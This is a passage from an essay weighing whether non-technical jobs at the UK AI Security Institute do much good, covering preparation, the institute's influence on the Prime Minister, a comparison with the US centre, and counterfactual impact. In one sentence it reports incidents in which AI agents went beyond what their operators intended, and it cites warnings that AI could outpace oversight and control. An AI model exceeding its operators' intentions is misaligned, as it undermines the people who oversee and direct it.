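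The kind of work probably matters more than the employer's name. A strategy associate writes papers and ministerial briefings, which is close to the experience AISI wants from a strategy lead. An operations associate would have to look for policy work to gain the same experience. Applicants can ask at interview what people who previously held the job went on to do.

### Whether to start in the civil service

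The most detailed advice on these careers is about the US. *AI policy in the US government*, by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that people who want these jobs don't need to be machine-learning researchers, but do need to understand how AI systems work, what policies people are proposing and where the main disagreements lie. It puts as much weight on political and relationship-building skills as on expertise, and warns that people who dislike Washington's culture of networking and status may be happier in research.

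80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level US civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. It is more positive about the civil service for people who are already fairly senior or have gained relevant career capital elsewhere. For people starting out, it recommends fellowships and sees junior think tank jobs as particularly good preparation for government.

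This argument applies only partly to AISI. It depends on junior staff having little influence until they are promoted, but some fairly junior AISI staff, such as the engagement officer and the Red Team adviser, already work close to senior decision-makers. AISI also advertises senior posts to outsiders, so people can leave, gain experience elsewhere and return at a higher grade.

The argument is stronger for AISI's operations jobs. Someone who spends three years processing grant claims may become very good at it without getting much closer to policy work. AISI is also small, so there may be no suitable opening at the next grade when they are ready for it. A graduate who wants to write policy may do better to start with a think tank job or fellowship. The operations associate post makes more sense for someone who wants a career in operations or grant-making.

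People considering the wider British civil service can start with 80,000 Hours' *UK Government* page, which links to a career review of civil service policy jobs.

### How to prepare

Both the adverts and 80,000 Hours favour people who can learn a technical subject and explain it clearly. One way to start is BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course, which 80,000 Hours recommends. It is selective and takes six days full time, or longer part time. Some of its former students went on to work at CAISI and GovAI.

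80,000 Hours also suggests writing publicly about AI policy. A useful exercise for AISI applicants is to turn one of the institute's research reports into a two-page briefing for a minister, covering what the researchers found, how sure they are and what the government could do. This is close to the strategy lead's interview task and gives applicants something to show other employers.

80,000 Hours says it isn't unusual for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington to have 20 to 30 informal networking conversations. But AISI has to recruit through open competition against published criteria, so talking to its staff is probably more useful for learning what a job is like than for getting it.

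In its job adverts, AISI also puts a lot of weight on finishing things. Applicants without much work experience can show they can do this by running a project with a budget, a deadline and other people involved, such as a conference or a volunteer programme. It helps to keep a record of what went wrong and how they fixed it, since interviewers are likely to ask.

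## How much good these jobs do

The case that a non-ML role at an AI safety institute does a lot of good depends on four claims:

1. The institute changes what governments or AI companies decide.
2. It needs policy, international, delivery and operations staff to do so.
3. The person who takes the job does it noticeably better than whoever would have had it otherwise.
4. The job does more good than the other things that person could do.

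All four conditions have to hold. An excellent adviser achieves little at an institute that everyone ignores, and a hire who is barely better than the runner-up adds little even at an influential institute. There is fairly good public evidence that the British institute influences ministers, but much less about which of its staff deserve the credit and almost none about how candidates compare.

### Whether AISI changes decisions

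The clearest recent evidence is de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, dated the letter 29 November, and Burnham read two passages from it the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models. They believed, though with much uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they also warned there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems.

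Burnham used the hearing to call for an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He wants it to cover human control of AI, openness from developers, independent checks and public benefit. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

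The AI Security Institute's letter had real influence, but it probably didn't cause all this by itself. The four-page letter reached Burnham on a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon he had his principles, his committee and a name for the agreement, the "Manchester Compact". He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. On the Saturday he had spoken to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind, and he told the MPs that his intervention came from those conversations as well as from the institute. The institute had probably been advising his office for some time, and the letter put that advice into a form he could read out in public. So far the result is a call for an agreement, and it is too early to know whether the G20 will agree to anything.

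The government also uses AISI's results in more routine business. In September, the AI minister told Parliament about several incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Without the institute, the government would have had to get a figure like that from the companies or an outside research group.

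Geoffrey Irving, who was about to leave AISI after serving as its chief scientist, is more enthusiastic. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes many cases of technical research shaping important policy choices, and gives two public examples. One is helping to get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. The other is AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, which British officials and other governments followed closely. Irving says much of the rest happens behind the scenes, so outsiders have to take it on trust. The testimony is useful, but the same post invites readers to apply to AISI, which Irving will continue to advise.

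Some of AISI's influence doesn't pass through ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and note that several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. AISI can change a company's decisions without writing a briefing, for example if the company fixes a flaw that AISI found in its safeguards.

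However, this work depends on the companies' goodwill. In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

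AISI regained access after 17 days, and had no legal means of getting it back sooner. If British officials helped persuade the White House to restore it, that would be a good example of what international staff can achieve. But Trump's representatives didn't immediately comment on the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Critics have concentrated on this weakness. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, a feature for the parliamentary magazine *The House*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. A few weeks later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which calls AISI's work "invaluable" but lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or stop its release. A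 company that disagrees with AISI about whether a model is safe therefore doesn't have to act.

This criticism is mainly about the powers Parliament has given AISI, not the quality of its work. AISI's limited powers make its current policy jobs less valuable, since the people in them can only advise. These jobs could become more valuable if the government decides to legislate, because it will then need officials who already understand how model testing works.

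Ministers seem to want more of what AISI produces. In October, HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the institute. This is probably part of the £500 million that the Prime Minister's Office says the Budget put towards testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. Funding is weaker evidence than a changed decision, though, because governments sometimes pay for advice and then ignore it.

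### The American comparison

CAISI is in a much weaker position. Its budget is about an eighth of AISI's, and the head of NIST is standing in as director. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems perform. In August, Congress had already begun asking why. The centre did release draft guidance for comment in late November, but outsiders can learn much less about what its tests find.

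Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials there could weaken or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both views have some merit. A centre with a small budget and no permanent leader has little influence to lose, and an adviser whose work reaches the president's staff might achieve more in a month than in a year of writing guidelines. But if the White House ignored a worrying result and the centre didn't publish it, nobody outside would know to ask about it.

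AISI is also close to the top of government. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, AISI's new Vice-Chair, would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). But AISI still publishes test results, and Burnham asked it to publish the November letter too.

The US government also makes some of its most important decisions about AI testing outside CAISI. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to these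 models. Writing such criteria would suit people with a policy background, but the work is only a proposal so far.

A policy job at CAISSI therefore probably does less good now than a similar one at AISI. A new director and a larger budget could change this quickly.

### Whether the influence depends on non-ML staff

The November letter is good evidence that AISI has influence, but we can't tell from it who inside the institute produced it. De Zoete and Burnikell signed it, and AISI's page for the letter names nobody else. The findings must have come largely from researchers, but a strategy lead or the directors themselves may have written the text.

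One small clue is that the AI Security Institute (AISI), in its June advert for a director, made the director responsible for policy, national security and operations, and left science to a chief research officer. If AISI kept this split after its leadership changed, the letter came from the side of the institute where most non-ML staff work.

Recruitment provides better evidence. Civil service rules normally require open competition, which is slow, while leading AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, describes how AISI dealt with this. DSIT made a business case for exceptions, and AISI designed a demanding interview process and reported regularly on its use of the exceptions. The Commission then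 allowed more exceptions.

None of this work required training a model, and without it AISI would probably have fewer of the researchers whose results ministers quote. The Commission is describing its own success, so it may be making the process sound smoother than it was, but this is a specific example of administrative work that increased what the institute could do.

Irving also gives non-research staff some credit. Some of the experiences Irving enjoyed most were meetings where machine-learning researchers, civil servants, lawyers and policy specialists worked out how the government should approach AI. Irving also thinks that government bureaucracy hinders AISI less than it used to, because the institute has earned more freedom through good results. Someone has to negotiate that freedom, and the strategy lead's duties include removing legal obstacles to research.

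80,000 Hours' more general argument for this kind of work is that putting a policy into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than having the idea, because someone has to get the details right and find wording that works. Its example is the American opioid crisis. Congress's major laws of 2016 and 2018 dealt mainly with prescriptions, but illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022.

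The argument fits regulators and government departments better than AISI, which has no laws to enforce. But it will apply to AISI's work on international standards. A standard that companies could meet by filling in a form would do little good, however sound the science behind it.

All this suggests that AISI needs capable non-ML staff, but it doesn't show that they are hard to find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the institute's "most critical asset", and DSIT justified the hiring exceptions by citing the shortage of AI and technical skills across government.

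### What one applicant adds

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. It can be much smaller than the value of the work. The numbers in this table are illustrative and based on an applicant who would do 100 units of useful work a year for two years.

| | Strong runner-up | Post would stay empty for a year |
|---|---|---|
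| Applicant takes the job | 200 | 200 |
| Applicant turns it down | 180: the runner-up does 90 a year | 120: colleagues cover 30 in the first year, and a new hire does 90 in the second |
| Difference the applicant makes | 20 | 80 |

The applicant does the same work in both cases but makes four times as much difference in the second. The figure of 20 may be slightly too low, because the runner-up will do something else, which could also be useful.

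AISI doesn't seem to have published how many people apply for its non-ML roles or how many of those roles it fails to fill. In some adverts, such as those for a strategy lead and a people operations lead, it plans to reject some applicants on their CVs alone and to keep reserve lists, which suggests that it expects plenty of good candidates. But much of this wording is standard in civil service adverts, so it may not reflect what AISI expected for a particular job.

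The closest figures cover only the upper grades of the senior civil service, from pay band 2 upwards. The Civil Service Commission found in its 2024–25 annual report that 60% of competitions at this level produced more than one candidate good enough to appoint, and 7% produced none. The remaining third must have produced exactly one, so about 35% of the competitions that found someone had no acceptable runner-up.

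If a job had a 65% chance of matching the first column and a 35% chance of matching the second, the applicant would make an average difference of about 41 units. More than two-thirds of this comes from the chance that there is no runner-up. That chance is probably much smaller for most non-ML roles, because they are at lower grades, where more people can do the work. A strategy associate or operations associate can reasonably assume that AISI could have hired someone else.

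Having an unusual combination of skills is a better reason to expect to make a large difference. AISI wanted its engagement officer to understand frontier AI deeply and to run projects across government, and few people who meet the nationality and vetting rules can do both. In the Commission's figures for the upper grades, 74% of appointees were already civil servants. An outsider who knows AI well may therefore be competing with an official who knows government well, and which of them would do more good depends on the post.

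### How these jobs can do harm

An applicant can also make things worse by taking the job. 80,000 Hours thinks working on AI policy in the US government carries a higher risk of accidentally doing harm than most other governance careers. An official could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, hold back very beneficial technology, or give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. These mistakes can last because reversing a bad policy is much harder than correcting a bad think tank report.

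False reassurance is a particular danger for an institute that can test a model but can't stop its release. If a minister tells Parliament that AISI has tested a model, many listeners will assume it passed. The adviser who drafts the minister's answer can explain that testing isn't approval, or leave that out to keep the answer short. An adviser who regularly leaves it out could do more harm than a slower, more careful runner-up for the job would. De Zoete and Burnikell avoided this mistake by stating plainly that current safety techniques may not be good enough.

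Tests can go wrong. AISI itself had reported one of the incidents that Narayan described to Parliament in September. Delivery staff manage a test's timetable, and an unrealistic deadline can make researchers less careful, so these staff can affect a test's safety even though they don't design its safeguards.

### Comparing the alternatives

An applicant also has to consider what else they could do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that taking a think tank job would make a difference of 50 units over two years. That is more than the 20 units from the AISI post with a strong runner-up, but less than the 80 from the post that would otherwise stay empty. The comparison only works if the applicant also subtracts what the think tank's runner-up would have done, which is easy to forget.

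People in many other jobs can influence the same decision, as happened in November. The MPs' report came out twelve days before Burnham's announcement, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote it, told Burnham that his principles echoed many of those in the report. A committee researcher or someone who briefs the head of an AI company may have contributed as much as an adviser at AISI. Irving left to start a nonprofit, and argues that independent groups can pursue approaches to AI safety that the companies neglect. A new nonprofit also needs people to run its hiring and finances, and may have fewer candidates for those jobs than AISI.

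The best argument for choosing AISI over these alternatives is probably timing. 80,000 Hours points out that opportunities to change policy can open and close quickly, and that people already in government are well placed to act on them. Britain's G20 presidency may be such an opportunity, since AISI is drafting standards for discussion and the Prime Minister wants an agreement during 2027. Timing matters a lot for someone who would write ministerial advice or negotiate with other governments, but much less for someone who would process grant claims, because that work is needed whatever the G20 decides.
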